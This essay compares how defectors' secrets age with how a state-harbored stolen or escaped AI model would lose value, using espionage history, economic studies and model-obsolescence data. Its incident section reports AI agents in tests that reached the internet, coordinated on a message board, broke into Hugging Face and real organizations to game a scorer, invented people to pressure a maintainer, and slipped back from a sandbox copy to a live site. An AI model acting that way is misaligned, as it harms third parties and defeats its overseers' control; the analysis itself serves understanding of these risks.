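# How a defector's secrets and a harbored AI system change in value and danger over time

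## What it would mean for a state to harbor an AI system

A defector is a person who gives up allegiance to one state for another in a way the first state regards as illegitimate. Defectors include dancers and chess players as well as soldiers and spies, but the comparison with AI concerns those who bring something a government wants. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, told Canada about Soviet espionage in the West, and the pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976 and gained asylum in the United States. The state that shelters such a person is the *host*. The state or service the person left is the *origin side*, a term that also applies to a company that developed an AI system and then lost it.

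An agent in place secretly switches loyalty but stays at the old post and reports from it to the new side. Such an agent can hand over this month's documents and perhaps next month's, whereas a defector's access ends on the day of departure. From then on, the host has a *stock of secrets*, which the defector can tell once and which then ages, and a *flow of new work*, which is whatever the defector produces after arrival. Some defections are fake, so the host also has to worry that the newcomer may still be serving the old side.

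A state that harbors an AI system receives a file containing the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model processes information and produces a response. People can copy weights like any other data. *Compute* means the chips and electricity needed to run or train AI systems. The *frontier* is the most capable systems that exist at a given date, so it changes over time. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run, such as GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A host could fall back on an open-weight model if it gave up the system it shelters. The best system it could run in that case is its *next-best system*.

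A *harbored AI* is an AI system that a host runs and protects against the will of its origin side, and whose aims the host cannot verify. A government that downloads an open-weight model is not harboring it, since the developer has agreed to the download. Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, doesn't count either, because it yields a new model that resembles the old one. It is closer to studying a foreign expert's answers than to taking the expert in. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had distilled American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

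A developer whose model weights are copied still has the model and can go on improving it, whereas the Soviet air force lost a pilot when Belenko defected. The developer also knows exactly what the host has, while a defector's home country has to reconstruct what the defector knew.

### Theft, escape and the incidents of 2026

No report of a state sheltering an AI system in this sense had surfaced by early December 2026. The two obvious ways it could happen are that someone steals the weights or that the system escapes on its own.

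Theft is easier to picture. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organization RAND. That level suggests that they can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings, which come from two unnamed people, describe a vulnerability rather than an actual theft.

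In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment. The last two have happened, but he still considers full escape hypothetical. His running example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store models and datasets.

The attack grew out of a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards against hacking, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* noted at the time.

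The trouble had begun earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. By May 26 an agent had reached the internet through the same service. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after an outage in early July, which wiped the notes, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. On July 10 one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the public web, and over the next two days agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until July 19, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected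 the two events on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI let in outside investigators, whose findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) had described models going after test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to compute the flags, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They went into Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. METR's staff relied heavily on AI agents, which were often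 unreliable, to read the transcripts, so its account of motive deserves somewhat more caution than its agent counts.

Other developers had smaller incidents. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*, three Anthropic models gained access to the systems of three real organizations while doing hacking exercises in an environment that an outside partner had left connected to the live internet. Two of the organizations learned of it only when Anthropic called. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a less well-documented list, dates the Google case to May and adds that in June an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

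The UK government's AI Security Institute saw 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs that July. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, during an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs. The company had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. When it moved them to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and found their way back to the real server. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный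 сайт*, a Russian-language summary of press coverage. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

No government invited, ran or hid the agents in any of these incidents, and nobody has reported an agent looking for a government that would. The July agents were trying to get a passing score. They also depended on their developer, OpenAI, throughout. They broke into other companies' machines, but the model behind them kept running on OpenAI's, and METR describes the attack winding down after many of the agents' runs terminated. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own compute. Even on that description, the chips were still OpenAI's, and OpenAI could stop the runs. A host state would supply compute that the origin side cannot switch off, which the July agents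 lacked.

### Three forms of harboring

It makes a good deal of difference what kind of thing the host has taken in.

In the simplest case, which is what theft would most likely produce, the host runs an unchanged copy of the weights as a tool. Staff set the tasks, and each session starts from the same file. The copy's underlying ability stays where it was on the day of the theft, although a host with plenty of chips can get more out of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe large gains from letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

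A host may use the copy as a tool, but that doesn't determine how the copy will behave. The ExploitGym agents were tools in this sense too. OpenAI later found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure on that test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get that software or those instructions. The lack of the developer's safeguards makes a stolen model more attractive for some purposes, as commentators usually assume, but the host's own networks would be the nearest targets for the unguarded model to attack.

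A harbored AI system could also be a running agent that has its own aims and offers the host something in return for compute and protection. This case is quite different from the others and most closely resembles a defector. Such an agent could withhold work, bargain over terms, or act on what it expects the host to do with it later. There is also the least evidence about this case, and any claim about it rests on models, experiments in artificial settings, and analogy with people.

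The host may also retrain the system, which changes its weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. If so, a host that could never have built the model might still be able to improve it. But retraining may also change the system's aims. OpenAI reviewed a training run that fed into the internal model behind the July attack, and found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent and that the training had then reinforced it. A foreign ministry's contractors would presumably do no better than OpenAI, which was training its own model and had its own monitoring.

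A host can move from one case to another, most easily by starting with a frozen copy and later retraining it, so conclusions about one case may not hold for the next. Obsolescence affects the frozen copy most, because it does not improve as newer models overtake it. All three kinds of system could produce new work for as long as the host pays for the compute. Whether a system grows more capable, or more dangerous in absolute terms, depends mainly on retraining. Promises, threats and loyalty make sense only for a system with aims of its own. The host cannot verify a system's aims, so it may believe it owns a tool when it is sheltering an agent.

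### Keep, exploit or discard

A host can *keep*, *exploit* or *discard* the system. Keeping it means retaining and protecting the weights, whether or not anyone runs them. Exploiting it means putting it to work. Discarding it means ending its use by deleting it, sealing it away or handing it over.

A host can exploit an AI system and still keep it. Debriefing uses up a defector's secrets, since the host needs to hear each one only once, but a model that has written one program can write another. Exploiting the system does expose the host to risk, because useful work requires giving it access to data, tools and networks. The host therefore has to decide both whether to run the system now and whether to keep it afterwards. It might run the system heavily for six months and then delete it, or store it unused in case it is needed later.

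The ways of discarding a system also differ in how final they are. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated its internal model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A host could do the same with a system it harbors, but anyone who holds the key can reverse it. Deletion is final only if no other copy exists. Handing over a system is less final than handing over a person, because the host can keep a copy and the side it came from would have trouble detecting that.

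A state that takes in a defector can expect the defector's secrets to lose value within years, and can plan for that. Does a harbored AI system lose value in the same way, and if not, what should the host do differently?

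## Why a defector's secrets go stale while a defector's skills may last

A defector's secrets lose their value within years through several processes, which run at different speeds. The host can affect only some of them. One leaves the information as good as it was but ends the host's need for the person who brought it. None of them reduces the person's skills, which is why some people who changed countries mattered to their hosts for a year or two and others for decades.

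### Three causes of decay

Some secrets expire because of events that would have happened even if the defector had stayed at home. A staff officer who defects in winter knows the date of the spring exercise, but by summer the exercise is over. Other secrets lose their value when officers retire, negotiations end or new aircraft replace old ones.

The origin side can also deliberately make secrets worthless. *Defectors Provide Immediate Gratification, But Spies Change History*, a Just Security article by a former CIA officer, describes how Russian counterintelligence reviews everything a defector ever had access to, picks out the most damaging items and quickly closes the gaps. Partly for this reason, the article rates defectors well below agents who stay at their posts. But the origin side can only do this if it knows that the person has defected and can reconstruct what the person knew.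 A host can try to keep the defection hidden. In 1980 the CIA smuggled Victor Sheymov, a KGB major who handled communications, ciphers and codes, out of Moscow with his family, hiding him and his daughter in a compartment of a car. The secrecy was meant to keep them alive, but it also protected the value of what he knew, because a service that hasn't noticed the loss of a cipher officer has no reason to change its ciphers.

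The host can still benefit when the origin side makes a defector's secrets useless. If a service recalls the agents whom a defector could have named, the host can no longer catch them, but they stop spying. Sometimes the fear of being named is enough to make an agent stop. Michael Sulick's introduction to Tellaray's *At Cold War's End* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Hanssen broke off contact with Russian intelligence for eight years, apparently because he was afraid that one of the many Soviet defectors of the time would expose him.

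The remaining cause is the debriefing. During the Cold War, the US government spent at least a year questioning a defector and helping them settle. By the end of that year, the information may still be current, but the host has it on file and analysts can use it without the defector, who has nothing left to trade.

### Which secrets last longest

How fast a defector's knowledge goes stale depends largely on how hard it would be for the side they left to change what they know about, so kinds of knowledge can be roughly ranked by that difficulty.

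Codes and passwords lose their value fastest once the origin side is alert, since replacing them is routine. Agents' names come next, because a service can warn or withdraw an agent soon after it learns of a defection. The names keep part of their value, though, since the agents did spy and a prosecutor may still want the names years later. Plans last until somebody carries them out or rewrites them, which may take weeks for a raid and years for a weapons program. Methods last longer still, because a service that has taught thousands of officers to recruit agents in a certain way cannot retrain them all just because one has left. An understanding of how an institution works loses value most slowly. It includes who defers to whom, which reports the leaders read, and what kind of failure ends a career, and an institution can hardly change such things even when it wants to.

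This ranking is based on reasoning about costs, not measurement, and some items will be exceptions. For example, a code can outlast a plan if its owners believe the code is safe.

Commercial secrets are a harder case, because a company often can't change what a thief has learned. Orbit Irrigation, an American maker of sprinkler systems, had a manager in China who told a competitor about its pricing strategy, and the competitor undercut Orbit. A firm can revise its prices more easily than a manufacturing process or a paint formula that its products depend on.

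Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against US firms between 1995 and 2024 and tracked the firms afterwards. Revenue and R&D spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years at firms where the spies succeeded, and the effects persisted for up to a decade. There was no such decline where the spies failed. In one failed attempt, the authorities arrested a technical director at the paint company Valspar before he could deliver the trade secrets he had downloaded. The comparison with failed attempts makes it more likely that the theft itself did the damage, rather than some weakness that had made the firms easy targets.

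The revenue losses fell mainly on firms in industries that spend relatively little on R&D, which fits the idea that secrets stay valuable longest in slow-moving fields. But a stolen secret can evidently hurt its former owner for ten years without helping the new one much. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of the cases, yet Kao and Tadepalli find no net gain in Chinese exports in the targeted sectors. Their sample also leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or disclosed, which may well be the ones that benefited the thieves most.

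### A half-life for secrets

The simplest way to put aging into numbers is to borrow the half-life from physics. Let S0 be the value of the stock of secrets on the day the defector arrives, and let h be the time in which the stock loses half its value. The value left after t years is then

S(t) = S0 × 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of two years, half the value is left after two years, a quarter after four, and about 18 percent after five, since 2^(−2.5) is roughly 0.177. The two years are an assumption for the sake of illustration. Shorter and longer half-lives give very different pictures:

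| Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 10 years | 93% | 87% | 71% |

A real defector brings several kinds of knowledge that lose value at different rates, so their total value has no single half-life. Suppose that 80 out of 100 points of value lie in operational details with a half-life of six months, and the other 20 in an understanding of the service with a half-life of ten years. About 39 points remain after one year, 22 after two and 14 after five, when nearly all the remaining value lies in the understanding of the service. A host that estimated a single half-life from the first year's losses would expect less than one point to remain after five years, and would write the defector off too early.

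The origin side's review doesn't fit the formula at all. A smooth curve assumes that the same fraction of the remaining value disappears in every month, which is reasonable when many small and unrelated changes add up. A review is one decision, or a burst of decisions within a few weeks, so its effect looks like a step. The value drifts down until the review, drops, and then drifts down again from a lower level. If the review wipes out a fraction c of what is left, the formula from that moment on becomes

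S(t) = S0 × (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h)

If the half-life is again two years and a review after three months cancels 70 percent of the remaining value, the stock falls at the review from about 92 percent of its original value to about 28 percent. A smooth half-life curve drawn through that later point would have a half-life of seven weeks and predict that under 1 percent of the value is left after a year. In the example 21 percent is left, because whatever the origin side could not change keeps aging at its old pace. The sudden drop also makes the time before the review unusually valuable, since a host that hears about an agent in the first week may catch the agent, while one that hears in the fourth month will probably find the agent gone.

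To account for debriefing, let D(t) be the share of the secrets that the defector has already told. If the defector vanished, the host would lose S(t) × (1 − D(t)). That product reaches zero on the last day of questioning, whatever the half-life. With a two-year half-life and a year of questioning, the information still has about 71 percent of its original value on that day, but the defector has none left to tell.

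Secrets also lose value during the debriefing. If the defector talks at an even pace for a year and covers topics in random order, the host receives on average about 85 percent of the secrets' original value when their half-life is two years, but only 54 percent when it is six months. The host therefore gets more value by asking first about the secrets that go stale fastest.

### After the debriefing

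The CIA officer John Tellaray did roughly that with a KGB officer he calls Nikolai. Not long after the Berlin Wall opened, Nikolai walked up to him at the gate of his house and demanded that the CIA put him and his family on the next plane to the United States. He intended to talk only after he had arrived and had a commitment to resettle him. This was sensible bargaining, because his secrets were his chief asset and he would have little left to offer once he had told them. Tellaray wanted information first, beginning with threats to US interests.

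CIA headquarters was lukewarm about Nikolai. According to Tellaray, some there thought a KGB officer was worth no more than a foreign taxi driver now that the Cold War was over. Nikolai's information was still current, but a secret can lose value when the people who would use it lose interest, just as it can when a cipher changes. Headquarters changed its mind when Tellaray began to send reports on matters of immediate importance.

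Nikolai eventually became an agent in place, handing over top-secret KGB documents while still at his post. Tellaray then arranged for the family to fly out through another country, and told the local security service only when Nikolai was in the air. Nikolai's debriefing in the United States produced hundreds of reports and led to the closure of several KGB networks in America and abroad. He then had a brief, unsuccessful job in a private company's security department. When Tellaray called him many years later, he was trading shares from home to supplement a CIA stipend.

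The account comes from the officer who ran the case, and a single case is weak evidence about rates. Still, it illustrates the difference between a defector's ability and the host's need for it. Nikolai presumably remained as able an intelligence officer as before, but the host had no second job for him that required that ability.

Ladislav Bittman specialized in disinformation for Czechoslovak intelligence before he defected to the United States in 1968. Four years later he was teaching at Boston University, where he founded a center for the study of disinformation in 1986. He retired in 1996 after a heart attack. By then Czechoslovakia no longer existed and its operational secrets from the 1960s probably interested few people besides historians, but he still understood how disinformation works well enough to teach a course on it.

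Viktor Belenko's MiG-25, which Just Security describes as an advanced fighter for its time, held secrets that engineers could learn by examining it, without relying on anyone's memory. But they could learn only what was in the plane, and newer aircraft would make that knowledge less useful.

### What stolen technology did for East Germany

East Germany offers unusually good data on what stolen knowledge is worth to a whole country, which individual careers can't show. Its foreign intelligence service, a branch of the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. The database survived the end of the regime by luck. It lists 189,725 items, with the arrival date, source and keywords for each.

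Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector, they compared the amount of information received over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. They controlled for patent applications in both countries and for the initial gap.

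An inflow of stolen information one standard deviation higher narrowed a sector's gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson ran the same test on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which had access to the Stasi's material. They found no comparable effect, so the result probably isn't explained by which West German industries happened to be growing.

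The size of the total gain is less certain than its direction. The 2017 working paper implies that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 percent lower in 1989. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), puts the figure at 13.3 percent.

The study doesn't show directly how long a stolen secret went on helping, because its model assumes that acquired knowledge hardly depreciates and its main results cover only the three years after each inflow. It does indicate that the benefit took time to arrive. The effect was smaller when Glitz and Meyersson used one-year instead of three-year intervals, presumably because a factory needs more than a year to turn a document into a better product. A technical secret can therefore be losing its novelty while its practical benefit is still growing, which the half-life formula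 doesn't allow for.

Electronics moved quickly, and espionage did not let East Germany catch up, even though the sector took in about 100,000 items, far more than any other. West German productivity in electronics went from 376 percent above the East German level in 1972 to 416 percent above it in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 562 percent without espionage, so the theft only slowed the growth of the gap. Delays made matters worse. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. The deliveries that the historian Kristie Macrakis traced in the database date from May to September 1988, at least a year and a half after his request.

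These informants were agents in place, so the Stasi received new secrets every year. The closest parallel to a defector in the study is the group of productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired, changed jobs or feared exposure. The sectors they had covered then received less information. Estimates based on these departures show a larger effect of espionage on productivity than the main estimates do, though the difference is not statistically significant. This result is what one would expect if the benefit depended on a continuing supply of secrets.

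Stasi evaluators gave their top grade to only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed, but those items produced most of the gain. Oddly, items with low grades also had some measurable effect, while those in the middle had none. The gain was also largest in sectors where East Germany was already fairly close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers there were better able to use what they received. A secret's value depends on the skill of the people who receive it as well as on its age.

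In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin doubts that the Stasi was as effective as its reputation suggests. He follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable spies, and argues that the service separated observing from interpreting in a way that undermined its work and wasted considerable time and resources. This can be reconciled with the statistics, because if a handful of items produced most of the gain, most of the effort went into the others.

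The spying also weakened East Germany's ability to produce new results of its own. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson suspect that much of the investment in espionage lost its value after German unification in 1990, when Western firms had decades of research experience and Eastern firms had lost their main source of know-how.

### The German rocket specialists in two countries

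After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the people who had built the V-2, the first long-range guided missile. These Germans were not defectors in the usual sense, because their country had lost the war and the Soviet Union moved many of them by force. At about the same time, both countries acquired people who knew the rocket, but they used them very differently.

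In July 1945, Soviet engineers set up an institute in Bleicherode, Germany, to reconstruct the V-2's flight control system, at first with 12 Germans. In the early hours of October 22, 1946, Soviet police and soldiers rounded up more than 2,500 German specialists from many industries and sent them, with about 4,000 relatives, by train to the Soviet Union. Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2 under Wernher von Braun, headed a group of about 170 there.

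The German rocket specialists were extremely useful for a short time. They helped Soviet engineers master the V-2 much sooner and start producing the R-1, a Soviet rocket based on it. After 1947 the Soviet program made very little use of them. It kept them apart from its own design work and later sent them home. Gröttrup returned to West Germany in December 1953.

Under Operation Paperclip the United States brought in more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians between 1945 and 1959, among them 127 engineers from the V-2 program. Here too, the government first wanted what they already knew, for the war against Japan and for military research afterwards. But once American engineers understood the V-2, it kept the Germans on to design new rockets. By 1969, what von Braun had known about the V-2 in 1945 would have been worth little to anyone, but the NASA center he directed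 had developed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon that year.

A half-life can't explain this difference, because knowledge of the V-2 aged at the same rate in both countries. The Soviet Union used its German specialists for what they already knew, and no longer needed them once its own engineers had learned it. This didn't mean the Germans lacked ability. After returning to West Germany, Gröttrup developed data processing systems and in 1967 invented an early form of the smart card.

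The Soviet policy of keeping the Germans away from its latest work may not have been foolish. A foreigner who works on the host's current designs learns the host's secrets and may one day take them home. Because the Germans had been kept away from that work, whatever they could tell Western interviewers was years out of date. The Soviet Union also had Sergei Korolev and a strong design bureau of its own, so it lost less by sending the Germans away than the United States would have. The two groups were also unequal from the start, since the Americans had secured von Braun himself. Still, the comparison shows that the same kind of person can be a productive engineer in one country and a source with nothing left to tell in another, depending on the work the host allows.

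### Émigré chemists

The rocket engineers are a small and famous group, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Broader evidence comes from the chemists whom the Nazi government drove out of German universities. These refugees brought expertise to the United States rather than state secrets, so they are a fairly clean test of what skills alone are worth.

A German law of April 7, 1933 forced Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their posts. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, identified 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, of whom 93 lost their positions and 26 went on to work in the United States. They counted US patents from 1920 to 1970 in 166 technology classes. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes, and only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. They compared the two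 groups of classes before and after 1933, leaving out the émigrés' own patents, to estimate how the émigrés affected invention by Americans.

The most cautious baseline estimate is an increase of 31 percent, or about 75 additional patents per class and year. A second method, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, gives 71 percent. They could not have chosen those fields with an American career in mind. The second figure may be higher partly because the United States did not get the best émigrés or let them into the most promising fields. Here again the host decided how much of a newcomer's skill to use. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

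The difference between the two sets of classes was close to zero before 1933, grew after the émigrés arrived, and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two or three decades later. The exact date of the peak is uncertain, because the estimates for individual years became much less precise when Moser and colleagues allowed each class its own earlier trend. But there is no sign that the émigrés' contribution faded within a few years.

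The émigrés achieved this mainly by drawing new people into their fields. Americans who were already patenting in those fields did not become more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, so most had not switched from another branch of chemistry. The émigrés' co-inventors became active from about 1940, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors also patented more, well into the 1960s.

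Skilled arrivals don't always have this effect. Moser and colleagues cite a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields came to the United States, possibly because both groups were competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. The host's net gain is what a newcomer produces minus what the newcomer displaces.

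### Stock and flow

The defectors, engineers and chemists differ in how much of their value came from secrets they brought with them and how much from new work. Secrets are worth the most on the day of arrival, but new work may eventually be worth more, even if it starts at almost nothing. If a chemist's work each year is worth a tenth of what a spy's secrets were worth on arrival, the chemist will match the most the spy could have contributed after ten years, and exceed it after that. The spy's actual contribution will be smaller than that maximum, because some of the secrets go stale before the host can use them.

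A defector's secrets go stale within years, but many defectors stay useful for longer because they can keep producing new work. The same distinction between stock and flow would apply to a harbored AI. The system might bring information about its developer, or weights from which engineers could infer something about how the developer trained it, and that stock would age much as Nikolai's did. The work it does after arrival would be a flow, as von Braun's was.

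A person's flow of new work has narrow limits, because a person can work in only one place at a time, for so many hours a day, over a single career. The émigré chemists were exceptionally able, yet the 13 who took out US patents obtained only about ten a year between them at their peak. The average émigré chemist was 45 in 1933, and the group's patenting declined from the mid-1950s as its members approached retirement. They passed on what they knew by working alongside others, but this took years for each new colleague and reproduced only part of their knowledge. A host with enough chips could run many exact copies of a harbored AI at once, and none of them would retire. However, the host's rivals might produce better AI systems every few months, whereas no rival of the United States was producing better rocket engineers than von Braun at that pace.

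## How quickly newer models overtake a harbored AI

Some of the information a harbored AI brings becomes outdated, as a defector's knowledge does. An escaped agent might carry working files with passwords, messages from other agents and pieces of its developer's code. Stolen weights probably contain much less of this, since developers have little reason to train a model on their own plans. But the weights do reveal the model's size and structure, along with some clues to how the developer trained it.

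These secrets probably go stale in the same order as a defector's, from passwords to plans to methods, but faster. A company that trains a new model every few months revises its methods far more often than an intelligence service does. If the developer kept good logs, it can also list every password and document the agent could access. The drop in value after the origin side's review would therefore come early and be steep, provided the developer notices the loss. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

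The host could also finish questioning the AI quickly by running many copies at once, but it would have to check the answers, because language models sometimes invent plausible details about themselves and their makers. Knowledge of the model's weaknesses might stay useful for longer. A host that has the weights can search for inputs that make the model break its rules, then try them on the copies the developer still sells. This works until the developer fixes the weakness or withdraws the model.

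These secrets are unlikely to be the main reason for harboring a system. The host mostly wants the work the system can do. A frozen model can keep doing the same work for years, but its value falls as other models improve.

### Rank, price and usefulness

People call a model obsolete when a better one comes out, when an equally good one becomes much cheaper, or when the older model can no longer do its job. The first two can happen without making the older model any less useful.

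The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient way to rank AI systems. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Among earlier kinds of model, the top score rose by 6 points a year. The 14-point rate comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that had the top score when they were released, most recently Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses scores as of September 1, 2026.

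No model keeps the lead for long. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

However, losing first place can mean very little. OpenAI's o3 led from April 16 to June 10, 2025, when o3-pro replaced it with a score of 147.5 against 147.1. The uncertainty in either score is several times larger than that difference. A state sheltering a copy of o3 would have had no reason to treat it differently on June 11.

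Prices have fallen even more sharply. In a January 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Ege Erdil found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, rivaled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. The full version of o1 had come out only the month before, and R1 scores about 3 points lower than o1 on the ECI.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives prices from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of different models. GPT-4 cost about $34 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That was more than 200 times the price of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost about 15 cents and scores roughly 10 points higher on the ECI.

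A host that already has the weights doesn't pay these prices, but it does pay for chips and electricity. If a smaller model can do the same work, the host is wasting compute on the harbored one. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson fitted trend lines to the best models that fit on such a card and to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the lines:

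| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users who compare answers) | 12.4 months |

The calculation covers conversations of only about 8,000 tokens, while the reasoning models of the time could average 20,000 tokens per answer. A gaming card is therefore poorly suited to tasks that an agent works on for hours. The saving would matter little to a government with its own data centers, but it could matter a good deal to a host with few chips.

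Usefulness is harder to measure than rank or price. The model's ability stays the same, but its usefulness can fall as the world changes. Programmers replace old software interfaces with new ones, and a frozen model keeps writing code for the old ones unless someone gives it the current manuals. In competitive work such as hacking or trading, usefulness also depends on the opponents. A model that could find flaws in a rival's software in January may find none in December if the rival has used a newer model to remove them.

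### How long people go on using old models

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them up to the end of 2025. The study used another language model to separate papers that had used a model to produce their results from papers that only mentioned it. It defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak.

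A model's use typically rises after release, peaks and then declines. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those released in 2022 after two, and those released in 2023 after a year and a half. Lifespans are 23 percent shorter with each later release year, so they shrink by more than half over three years. The study leaves out models whose use was still rising when the data ended, so true lifespans are probably somewhat longer than the estimates. Trišović still found the shortening after changing the minimum age for inclusion.

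A model's year of release predicted its lifespan better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open. The data do not show why, but the simplest explanation is that a model's working life depends mostly on the models released after it. If so, a host can't tell from examining a stolen model how long it will stay worth running.

Some scientists also had to stop using a model because its provider withdrew it or changed its behavior. A host with its own copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely, as can a researcher who has archived an open-weight model.

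The OpenRouter data offer a tougher test of whether people stick with old models, because users there can switch easily. Most left a given model within a few months. But about 40 percent of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later, as were a similar share of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May. By November, GPT-5 had been available for three months and scored about 4 points higher on the ECI than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

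Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that a model keeps users when it is the first to solve a problem for them, because they then build their software around it. This is plausible, but most of the researchers work for OpenRouter, and they couldn't see what users were asking for. People still paid $34 for GPT-4 after much cheaper models had overtaken it by a wide margin. The researchers take this as a sign that users reserve GPT-4 for the most demanding tasks, but it seems likelier that users had old software that nobody wanted to rewrite and test again.

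A host that has built its systems around a harbored AI may keep using it for some time after a better one is available, because switching takes time and work. Its continued use therefore doesn't show that it is better than the available replacement.

### The next-best system

News about the frontier shows how far the host is behind the leaders, but whether the harbored AI is still worth having depends on what the host could run instead. If a new American model scores 15 points higher than the harbored AI but the host has no access to it, the harbored AI may still be the best system the host can use. A state with a leading developer of its own, however, might gain almost nothing from a stolen model, even one at the top of the index.

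For most states, the next-best system would probably be an open-weight model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points from January 1 to May 28, 2026. If the host acquires a frontier model, 8 points is therefore a reasonable guess at its initial lead.

Let L0 be the lead on the day the system arrives, in ECI points, and let r be the number of points by which the next-best system improves each year. As long as the host leaves the harbored AI unchanged, its lead after t years is

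L(t) = L0 − r × t

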